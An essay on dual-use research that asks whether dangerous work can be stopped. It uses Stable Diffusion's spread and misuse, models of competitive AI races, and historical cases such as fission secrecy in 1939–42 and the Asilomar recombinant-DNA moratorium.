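# Can Dangerous Research Be Stopped, and Can Law Contain the Harms of AI?

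## What counts as dual-use research, and who can stop it?

Dual-use research produces results that people can use directly for both beneficial and harmful ends. A virologist who works out how a flu virus spreads between mammals helps people who design vaccines, but also helps anyone who wants to start an epidemic. Scientists and governments have argued since at least 1939 about whether anyone can persuade or force researchers to avoid such work. Much of that argument now concerns artificial intelligence (AI), especially generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code.

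### The senses of "dual use"

"Dual-use research" has several senses, which call for different controls. The older sense contrasts military with civilian use. *When scientific advances can both help and hurt humanity* (Evans and Commins, 2017) gives the example of thiodiglycol, a common solvent found in some cosmetics and also used to make mustard gas. Governments mostly care about who gets such goods, so the 42 countries of the Australia Group jointly control exports of materials that could go into chemical weapons. Military uses in this sense are not necessarily bad. Packet switching, the technique underlying the internet, began as a way for military installations to communicate during a nuclear war.

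In biology, and in most current policy, dual use means that the same work can help people or hurt them. *Limits of Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, dates this sense to after 2001, when researchers in Australia accidentally created a mousepox virus with 100% lethality. It doesn't match the military sense well. An equally lethal smallpox virus would have obvious malign uses but little military use, because an army could not control it after release. An apocalyptic cult might use it anyway. Reports from the US National Academies in 2004 and 2017 rejected export controls, the usual tool for military goods, as a way to handle this kind of research.

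Evans and Commins also contrast offence with defence. Between 1997 and 2000, American researchers in a project called Clear Vision tried to rebuild Soviet bomblets for spreading biological weapons. The United States maintains that it aimed to protect Americans. Critics could call the same work a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such arms. The dispute is over what the researchers intended, but intentions don't reliably predict what happens later. Most people who do dual-use research intend only the benefit, and the harm comes when somebody else misuses the result or a laboratory has an accident.

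A definition that loose covers nearly everything, including hammers. In *A note on the definition of “dual use”*, Forge (2010) argued that the mere possibility of misuse should not be enough, and that a classification should consider whether anyone is able and willing to misuse the thing.

Biology policy narrowed the idea differently, with the category "dual-use research of concern". The *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, from the US health department's preparedness agency (ASPR), reproduces the American definition of 2012. That definition covered life-science research that experts could reasonably expect to yield knowledge or products that could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) replaced "directly" with a more usable test, whether someone could do the harm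 "with no, or only minor, modification". The threat had to be to public health, agriculture, the environment, military materiel or national security. An outcome was "reasonably anticipated" if specialists would give it a non-trivial likelihood, which excluded results that were technically possible but very unlikely. For the broader of the policy's two categories, a project also had to involve a listed pathogen or toxin and one of nine listed outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible.

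*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced that policy on July 20 and dropped the list of agents. The new category is "dangerous gain-of-function" research, defined as work with any biological agent that seeks, achieves or substantially risks one of seven outcomes, and that could have significant negative consequences for society. Purely computational research, including the use of software to design new organisms, is outside the prohibition unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern. An AI model can therefore be dual-use in the ordinary sense without falling into the official category.

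### The chain from research to harm

Several steps lie between a dual-use idea and an injured person, and different people have power at each of them.

| Link | Who can act | With what tool |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Researcher, employer, funder | Choose another question; refuse approval; refuse money |
| Experiment | Researcher, employer, funder | Halt or redesign the work; withdraw the grant |
| Publication | Researcher, journal, government | Withhold details; review more strictly or decline the paper; classify the work or control its export |
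| Product | Company, government | Build in safeguards or keep the technology in-house; impose an advance rule, meaning a legal requirement that applies before any harm, such as a licence, a mandatory test or a ban |
| Use | Company, hosting site, government | Close accounts; delete files; prohibit the use |
| Harm | Hosting site, police | Take material down; arrest the offender |
| Remedy | Court | Order compensation; order the conduct to end; pass sentence |

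The 2026 biology policy operates at the top of this table, through federal funding. Before applying for a federal grant, a researcher must attest in writing whether the project meets the definition. The employer must set up a review committee of at least five qualified members. Research that might meet the definition goes to an independent body, which makes a recommendation to the funder. If a funded project becomes dangerous, the researcher must halt it immediately and report it within 24 hours. A violation can lead to up to five years of ineligibility for federal life-science funding. For journals, the policy suggests only that editors "could consider" stricter review.

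Institutions that take no federal money fall outside all of this, though they are strongly encouraged to do something equivalent. The U.S. Government concedes that stopping all such work would require a new statute. This gap matters a good deal for AI, because threatening to withdraw a grant has no effect on a company that never applied for one.

### One image model, from idea to court

Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description into a picture, has now gone through the whole chain. It began as an attempt to reduce the computing needed for diffusion models. These models learn by removing random noise that has been added to images, and a trained model can then turn pure noise into a new picture. Training the best ones could take 150 to 1,000 days on a single high-end chip, which shut out most researchers. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach,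 Blattmann and colleagues (2021) proposed running the process on a compressed version of the image instead. The German Research Foundation and a German economics ministry project on safe AI for automated driving funded the work. Even a cautious grant officer would probably have found nothing to object to.

On the task of filling in missing parts of a picture, the compressed method was at least 2.7 times faster than the uncompressed one and scored better on image quality. In the paper, published in December 2021, Rombach and colleagues called generative image models "a double-edged sword". They noted that cheaper methods make manipulated images easier to produce, and named deepfakes as a common problem that disproportionately affects women. A deepfake is a synthetic image, video or recording of an identifiable person that looks or sounds authentic. The team released its trained models along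 with the paper, and could hardly have offered the benefit of cheap, wide access without also making misuse easier.

A trained model is a fixed program plus a very large set of numbers, called weights, which hold everything the model has learned. Training means finding good values for the weights. The computer takes a captioned picture, adds noise, has the model guess what noise was added, measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It then repeats the process many times. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, from the university group behind the method, lists 431,000 such steps for the first version, with 2,048 images in each. The group used 256 specialised chips and estimated 150,000 chip-hours in total, or about 24 days with all the chips running.

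Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described the result of all that computing as "a single file" of a few gigabytes. The company made the model public in August 2022, after a short stage when only researchers had access. Willison (2022), a programmer writing the same week, identified the crucial difference from rival systems: "they released the whole thing." Stable Diffusion is now called an open-weight model because anyone can copy, run and alter its weights. With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's computers and users send in requests, so the developer can filter those requests, change the model or switch it off.

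Stability AI attached conditions to the model's use. The licence made users responsible for using it ethically and legally, and the software included a filter for unwanted images, which users could "readily" adjust. The model card listed impersonation without consent as a misuse and stated that the model was not fit for use in products without further safeguards. None of these measures let the company stop someone who had downloaded the file and chose to ignore them.

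*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) searched two public sites, Hugging Face and Civitai, and found almost 35,000 models altered to depict real people. They were built on Stable Diffusion and a later open model called Flux, and had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. In a sample of 2,000 examined more closely, 96% depicted women. The usual method is fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a few chosen pictures, which in this form adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It takes as few as 20 images and 15 minutes on a good home computer. Stable Diffusion's original training took 150,000 chip-hours, so a control on large-scale computing could have reached Stability AI but would not affect the person doing the fine-tuning.

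Hawkins and colleagues judged the models by their names, tags and descriptions and generated no images, so their counts measure the supply of tools and provide little evidence about the number of victims. The counts also leave out whatever circulates in private. A study by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, provides evidence of the harm itself. Its analysts examined more than 11,000 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Part of the problem came from the training images. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, found many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in the collection from which Stable Diffusion's developers had drawn.

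The courts are the last to act, and they have only started. In 2024 the Justice Department charged a Wisconsin man, Steven Anderegg, alleging that he had used Stable Diffusion to make thousands of realistic sexual images of children. On August 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of one charge, possession, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Anderegg* (2026). The court held that the US Constitution's free speech protection covers possessing such images at home when they show no particular child, according to PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected*. The dismissal did not extend to the charges of producing and distributing them. Toolmakers also face lawsuits. Huo (2026), in *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*, reported on people suing Stability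 AI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI over sexual images of themselves as children.

In August 2024, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had become notorious for abuse images, from Hugging Face. Runway had made this version with computing paid for by Stability AI, and it called the removal a "planned deprecation", as ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported. By then users had downloaded the model more than 6 million times in a single month, and IEEE Spectrum found it still available on Civitai, along with hundreds of derivatives. It was soon back on Hugging Face too. Hugging Face has since listed a re-uploaded copy, last updated on September 7, 2024, with 2.36 million downloads, and another user posted what Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page calls an "archival re-upload".

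A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. Each copy is as good as the original and runs without any contact with the developer. Deleting the file from every website does nothing to the copies on private disks. A carmaker can recall a car because it is a single object with an owner, but nobody knows how many copies of Stable Diffusion exist.

### Four things people mean by "stopping"

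Disputes about whether research can be stopped often fail to distinguish between four kinds of restraint. Restraint here means deciding not to do, to delay or to limit work that somebody could do.

Permanent abandonment means giving up a line of work with no plan to return to it. The 2026 policy is meant to achieve this for dangerous gain-of-function research. In the government's view, nobody should undertake such research "in any circumstance", but the policy binds only those who take federal money.

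A moratorium is an agreed or imposed stop that ends on a set date or when a condition is met. The same policy keeps one in place on federally funded work that might qualify as dangerous gain-of-function research until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the new reviews.

Slowing lets the work continue at a lower speed. A 90-day review slows a project, even one that is eventually approved. In AI this is usually called pacing, which means slowing the improvement of capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

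Limits on publication or use allow the research but restrict who learns the results or what they may do with them. Evans and Commins list the options discussed at a National Academies meeting in January 2017: security classification, export controls, and trusting scientists to be careful about what they disclose. The participants reached no firm conclusion. Stable Diffusion's licence and its brief researchers-only stage were both limits of this kind.

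Evidence about one of these does not settle the others. Even if no country has ever permanently given up a useful technology, a two-year delay may still be possible, and it may be worth having if people use the time well. A successful moratorium on a few experiments is also weak evidence that anyone could abolish a whole field.

Two claims recur in these disputes. The first is that nobody can restrain researchers, chiefly because if one group abstains, another will do the same work. The second is that law can therefore serve as the last line of defence, by punishing misuse and making those who cause harm pay for it, which should also deter others. The second claim does not clearly follow from the first. If every earlier attempt at control fails, law may well be all that is left, but that does not make it strong enough to serve as a defence.

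## If one group stops, will another do the work anyway?

According to the replaceability argument, abstaining from research achieves nothing because someone else will do the same work. Leaders of AI companies have called a pause infeasible for much the same reason. The argument rests on the assumptions that a discovery doesn't depend on any particular person and that someone who steps aside changes nothing else. Companies and governments usually add that whoever stops will lose out to competitors. All of these claims are partly true, but even together they don't quite show that restraint is pointless.

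### Discoveries made more than once

*Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a 1922 paper by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 inventions that several people made independently at about the same time, according to AcaWiki's summary. Five men had a claim to the steamboat, and at least six claimed to be the first to put electric motors on railways. Kelly (2010) quotes the question that Ogburn and Thomas drew from this: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

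Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further and proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", so the ones made only once need explaining. The University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives Henry Cavendish as one of Merton's examples. Many of Cavendish's discoveries were still unknown when he died, and other scientists later made them again.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, also wrote that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Investigators turn to problems that offer money, jobs and prestige, which funders and employers can move elsewhere. So even on Merton's account, a field that loses its support may not produce its "inevitable" results for a long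 time.

A list of discoveries made independently by more than one person can't show how common they are, because nobody compiles the matching list of things discovered once. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects better measurements. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% had been beaten to a result at some point in their careers, but only 1.2% had already been beaten on their current project. Clancy estimates from this that a typical project has about a 2.5% risk of being beaten to its result. In structural biology, where researchers deposit the shapes of proteins in a shared database before publication, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. For American patents the figure is around 0.02%, even on generous assumptions.

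At these rates, a scientist who abandons an average paper will probably not be replaced for decades, if ever. If there is a 2% chance each year that someone else publishes the idea, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. At 3% a year, it is 54%.

Important ideas are more likely to be rediscovered, because more people pursue them. The most popular group of related proteins in the database attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy uses a 10% annual chance of rediscovery to illustrate an important paper. At that rate, the chance that the idea stays undiscovered for 20 years falls to 12%. This is a problem for advocates of restraint, because the research people most want to stop is often obviously important. Even so, a 10% annual rate gives an even chance that rediscovery takes more than about six and a half years. The rate could be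 much higher in a field where several rich companies are pursuing the same goal.

Accidental discoveries are a partial exception. Lemley argues in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more teams invent almost every significant technology at nearly the same time, but that the exceptions often began with an accident or an experimental error. The lethal mousepox virus of 2001 was created by accident. Someone who stumbles on a danger that nobody was looking for may be better able to keep it out of the world than the leader of a crowded field.

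Li, Lin and Wu tried to test Merton's idea in *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025), using a database of more than 40 million articles. They looked for papers that had displaced the same predecessor, meaning that later authors cited the new papers instead of the old one. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, for instance, both reworked Kurt Gödel's 1931 results on the limits of mathematical proof. Li and colleagues found that breakthroughs of this kind come in groups, and concluded that such breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions.

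This is weaker evidence than the size of the database suggests. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026), a critique of the measure Li and colleagues used, points out that a high score may reflect only a change in what people cite. Two papers can also displace a third without being the same discovery. Li and colleagues accept that funding and infrastructure shape how and when breakthroughs happen, and an advocate of delay may only need to change when they happen.

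### "If I don't, someone else will"

But a replacement may really be waiting. The British philosopher Glover considers such a case in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", a 1975 paper whose Polish version is *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). A scientist takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else would take the job. Glover observes that if this is a good excuse, it excuses almost anything, since someone can always be found to work as a hired killer.

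In the paper's best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. A week later they have some qualms about doing it again. Then they realize that each bowl holds 100 beans and that nobody would notice the loss of one, so each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any one villager. Glover takes this to show that tiny harms don't count as zero. Each bandit took 100 of the 10,000 beans and is responsible for a hundredth of the damage, which is one whole lunch.

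The bandit example counters the excuse that one's own share is too small to matter, but not the replaceability argument. A bandit who stays at home leaves 100 beans in the bowls only if no hundred-and-first bandit is waiting to take his place.

Glover doesn't think the replacement argument can be answered by asking "what if everyone did that?" A full description of the act has to include the fact that someone else is ready to do it, so the question leads to the same answer as asking about the single act. He thinks side effects are a more promising reason to refuse. The other applicants for the weapons job probably don't care much about social usefulness, so a scientist who declines it can do some useful work that they would not have done. Refusing on principle may also influence colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite.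 Someone who takes the job intending to work as slowly as possible may find that the habit of deceit spreads.

He concedes that this isn't always enough. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might, on balance, do better to accept.

Derek Parfit, another British philosopher, changed his mind about whether an act can be wrong if the harm would have happened without it. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, Parfit (1984) held that it can, if the act belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) withdrew this: "I now believe that the mistake was mine". If he was right the second time, a scientist deciding whether to refuse has to ask what refusing would change, which depends on who the replacement would be. Employers generally hire the best candidate they can get, so the replacement is likely to be somewhat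 slower or less able, which would set the project back even if it goes ahead.

People can also refuse without expecting to prevent anything. Glover quotes Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's view that lies may come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through him. The fact that someone else will do the work is no objection to this kind of refusal. Glover objects instead that it may keep one person's hands clean while leaving others worse off.

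### What competition does

Companies and governments also worry that if they stop, a rival will win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

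A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If one team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and beating a rival is worth s × e to it, where e is the enmity between teams. But with n teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut makes disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that value is more than 1. When every team chooses this level, none can do better by changing its own level alone. Adding teams or increasing enmity reduces safety.

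Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know only their own capability, and when they know everyone's. When µ is 2, the largest possible lead in capability counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution, and their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
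| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Surprisingly, information can make a race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader who sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. Teams that know nothing about their own or their rivals' capability have neither reason. This is a problem for monitoring an agreement, because monitoring shows rivals where they stand. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy, in turn, makes trust harder to build. They also found an exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams reduce the danger, because the winner is then less likely to be one of the weak teams that gambled.

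The model gives no team the option of leaving, so these results alone don't show that a team should never stop. If one of five teams leaves and nobody replaces it, the formula for the no-information case puts the chance of disaster under full enmity at 50%, down from 60%, but the departing team's expected payoff falls from 0.08 to 0. With enmity at 0.5, the remaining four teams choose complete safety, and the departing team's expected payoff rises slightly, from 0.48 to 0.50. Stopping therefore leaves a team worse off when the rivals hate each other, but may not when they merely prefer to win.

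These figures are based on five identical teams, with no newcomers. If the team that leaves is the most careful of the five, or if a sixth is waiting to join, leaving could do nothing or make matters worse.

### One optimist is enough

Dangerous work can also go ahead when nobody is competing and everyone means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who can each carry out a project alone and who each judge honestly whether it would do more good than harm. Their judgements vary, and the project goes ahead if the most optimistic person approves, even if nobody else does. Bostrom and colleagues call the resulting excess of bad projects the unilateralist's curse.

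Suppose the project is harmful, and each actor independently has a 10% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 10% with one actor, 41% with five (1 − 0.9⁵), and 88% with twenty. Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits. In 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, decided that introducing a few "could do little harm", and rabbits went on to ruin large areas of farmland.

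Whether someone else will do the work depends heavily on how many people can, and that number varies between the stages from research to harm. Few groups could have trained Stable Diffusion, but many people can fine-tune it. Restraint is far more likely to work at a stage where only a few organisations can act than at one where millions of people can.

The calculation also assumes that the actors decide independently. If they share their reasoning, the optimist may learn why everyone else held back. When they can't, Bostrom and colleagues recommend that each be slower to act than their own judgement suggests. In one version of their model, with four actors, each should go ahead only if the project looks better than neutral by at least one standard deviation, a measure of how much the estimates typically err. This is sensible advice for conscientious people, but it won't influence anyone who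 wants to profit or cause harm.

The curse also works in reverse. When a project needs everyone's cooperation, one overly pessimistic person can block it even if it would do good, just as a single veto can block a resolution in the UN Security Council.

### Eventually, and when

With enough actors and enough years, the chance that everyone holds back approaches zero. Nick Bostrom, who helped develop both the race model and the curse, made a general version of this claim in a 2009 essay, *The Future of Humanity*. His technological completion conjecture is that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

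That condition matters because the collapse of civilisation would end such efforts, and a lasting worldwide ban might too. Bostrom also allowed that the conjecture would be false if research in general continued but people never developed some particular technology that they could have. Permanent restraint aims for this outcome, and history has some possible examples of technologies that people could have pursued but gave up. The conjecture also includes no timeline. Bostrom himself has argued that the order of inventions matters, and that people should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them.

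Deciding when to intervene is also difficult because of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early in its life, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Stable Diffusion fits half of Collingridge's dilemma. Nobody could recall the model once it had spread, but its makers had foreseen deepfakes and warned of them from the start. Collingridge still thought control was possible. He advised people to choose technologies that they could correct later, which is a reason to prefer a closed model to an open-weight one.

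Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wanted something much more drastic. "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Wired*, April 2000) argued for "relinquishment", or giving up the most dangerous lines of work in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large plants, but Joy feared that the newer technologies would need little more than knowledge and that their products could copy themselves. He proposed international verification and a strict ethical code for scientists.

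The danger Joy described makes the remedy harder to apply. If small groups can do the work with ordinary equipment, inspectors would have to check a huge number of laboratories. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had alarmed Joy, answered that people should relinquish only narrow and specific applications. Joy could reply that the difficulty of inspection is a reason to act before the equipment becomes ordinary.

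### What a few months can buy

Imagine a company with a model that finds security holes in water utilities' software. Its nearest rival is four months behind. A public release would help attackers, and the utilities have just begun repairs that will take six months at a steady pace.

If the company releases the model now, every utility is exposed at first, and the number falls steadily to zero over six months, which equals three months of full exposure. If the company abstains, its rival releases a similar model four months later. By then only a third of the utilities are still open to attack, and they finish their repairs over the next two months, which equals a third of a month of full exposure. The technology still arrives and the rival makes the money, but the delay removes eight-ninths of the exposure.

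The benefit can vanish under different assumptions. If the utilities don't start repairs until an attack tool appears, abstaining only moves the same three months of exposure to later in the year. If repairs take ten years, a four-month delay removes only about 7% of the exposure. A delay is valuable when somebody uses it to prepare and the preparation takes about as long as the delay.

The delay also hurts honest users, who must wait for the model too. And the company might have given the utilities private access before release, which a careless rival would not do. Abstaining could then leave everyone worse off, which seems a better argument against it than the claim that it changes nothing. However, competitors learn from a leader's success that something is possible, and often how to do it, so without the leader the rival might need longer than four months.

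### Does believing it make it true?

Whether a rival carries on depends partly on what it expects others to do. Glover describes spirals, in which each person's choice affects the next person's. For example, when people sell a currency, confidence in it falls, so more people sell.

Moratoriums can unravel in the same way. Suppose five companies would each stop if they were at least 60% confident that the other four would. If each company thinks every rival is 90% likely to stop, it is 66% confident (0.9⁴) that all four will, so everyone stops. If each thinks every rival is 80% likely to stop, its confidence falls to 41%, so nobody stops, which seems to confirm their doubts about each other. The companies have the same preferences in both cases. A public figure who keeps repeating that nobody will ever stop may help lower their estimates from 90% to 80%.

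Some of the evidence for inevitability has this problem too. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kelly cites trends that "don't waver despite attempts to shift them", such as Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. But for years chip companies planned their work around a shared industry roadmap that assumed the doubling would continue, so the trend was partly a target they had set themselves.

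A government that thinks a weapon will decide a war may build it whatever others do, and in that case the people who called restraint futile were right. But governments and scientists can also misjudge their rivals. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might make a bomb possible, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he told colleagues, because he thought the Germans were probably working on one. According to Bostrom and colleagues, Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

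## Have scientists ever stopped themselves?

In 1939, while Rotblat was keeping his idea to himself, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade every nuclear laboratory outside the dictatorships to keep quiet too, and he nearly succeeded. Biologists have since tried to limit their own work on recombinant DNA, edited human embryos and mirror-image bacteria, and virologists paused some bird flu research in 2012. These attempts are about the best evidence there is on whether researchers can stop before a government makes them.

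### Nuclear fission

A neutron that hits a uranium nucleus can split it. If the split releases more than one new neutron, those neutrons can split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction could release enough energy for a power station or a bomb. Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933, before anyone knew which element would sustain one. The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He expected people to find this "premature" until it was too late, and Britain's leading physicists showed little enthusiasm for it.

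Szilard was in New York in January 1939 when he heard that uranium splits. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst. In early February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work in Paris, about bombs that would be dangerous in the hands of "certain governments". Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, describing his own fission research without mentioning secrecy.

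By mid-March both groups had found that fission releases neutrons, and German troops had occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. The French published this first result. Fermi still disliked secrecy but went along with the majority of his colleagues and asked the *Physical Review* to hold Columbia's papers. On March 31 Szilard and another refugee, Victor Weisskopf, cabled Paris and proposed that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

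Two prominent British physicists quickly backed the plan, a competing group in Washington promised to withhold its future papers, and Niels Bohr agreed to cooperate, although he doubted that anyone could keep the secret. That left the French as the only group that had not agreed.

Joliot decided to publish. He believed in open science, and he thought a bomb was many years off. He also assumed that others would publish if he didn't, which could cost him the money he needed to develop nuclear power. As far as he knew, only two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group were behind the pact. An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had beaten him to his discovery, so it no longer seemed to be a secret. Weart suggests that the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

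The agreement had lasted about three weeks. On April 22 *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, alerted their governments.

Szilard tried again in 1940. He withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a finished thesis. He also proposed a fund to compensate young physicists who gave up publications, since they had reputations to make. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper predicting that a reactor could make a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Turner hadn't realised that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb, and Szilard got him to delay publication.

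On June 15 two physicists at Berkeley, who had not seen the connection with fission, published the first step of that same route. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist who had just joined the National Academy of Sciences, set up a committee to read papers on fission before journals printed them. Journal editors agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled everything published on fission in the United States. The government took no part in the arrangement, which lasted until the Manhattan Project, the Allied bomb programme, brought the research under military control in June 1942.

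The physicists stopped publishing but kept doing the research, so even complete secrecy would not have prevented the bomb. They hoped to keep the bomb from Germany, and the usual evidence that they helped to do so concerns graphite. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite might work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the number secret, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, took Szilard's side. In January 1941 German physicists measured much higher absorption and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart concluded that publishing Fermi's number might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

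This probably gives secrecy too much credit. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reworked the wartime data and found that both sides had used the same wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, which threw off their absorption figures by about 20%. More importantly, the German graphite was worse because it contained more boron, a strong neutron absorber, than any graphite Fermi's group considered. Germany had stopped receiving American petroleum coke, the raw material for the purest graphite, in January 1940. The German physicist Wilhelm Hanle detected the boron in April 1941. The German army knew about it by February 1942 and still judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. With Fermi's number, the Germans would have known that pure carbon worked. They would still have needed a source of it, though they might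 have looked harder for one.

Secrecy can also alert rivals, because competent scientists are likely to notice when others suddenly stop publishing on a promising subject. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics, inferred that the Americans had a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one. It is unclear how much his letter mattered. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked out in 1940 that a uranium bomb was feasible, wrote in The New York Review of Books that he doubted the letter would have been enough by itself. Soviet spies had already obtained a British report concluding that a bomb could be built. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov*, nobody knows whether Stalin even saw the letter.

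### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. They worried that harmless bacteria might pick up cancer-causing genes and dangerous ones might become resistant to antibiotics. The work needed only benchtop equipment and could be done in ordinary city laboratories, so an accident could affect people living nearby.

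Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already given up a plan to put a tumour virus's genes into bacteria. Two years later, when other scientists began asking for plasmids, the small rings of DNA used to carry genes into bacteria, some of them wanted to do exactly what he had decided against, according to Time's *Doomsday*. His refusal had caused a short delay, much as one would expect from the replaceability argument.

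In July 1974, Berg and a group of colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* asking for a voluntary moratorium on two types of experiment, while the rest of molecular biology continued. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes the two types: giving bacteria kinds of resistance that their species did not already have, and attaching genes from animal viruses to plasmids. The letter also said that work joining animal DNA to plasmids should not "be undertaken lightly".

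In February 1975 the researchers met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They agreed to match each experiment to a level of containment, using secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments would stay off limits. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the 1974 letter, now objected, as did Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate. They warned that regulating risks nobody could measure might bring police into the laboratory, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015).

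The voluntary stop mostly held until June 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines for everyone it funded. Researchers who ignored them now risked their grants. The first prominent breach came in 1977 at the University of California, San Francisco. A group competing to copy the gene for insulin, which had obvious commercial value, used a plasmid NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid.

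The Soviet Union was a more serious exception. It signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, but for the next two decades it ran a huge secret weapons programme that used genetic engineering. Biosafety Now's *spineless again* quotes Matthew Cobb, a zoologist and historian at the University of Manchester, who argues that the Asilomar organisers deliberately took biological weapons off the agenda.

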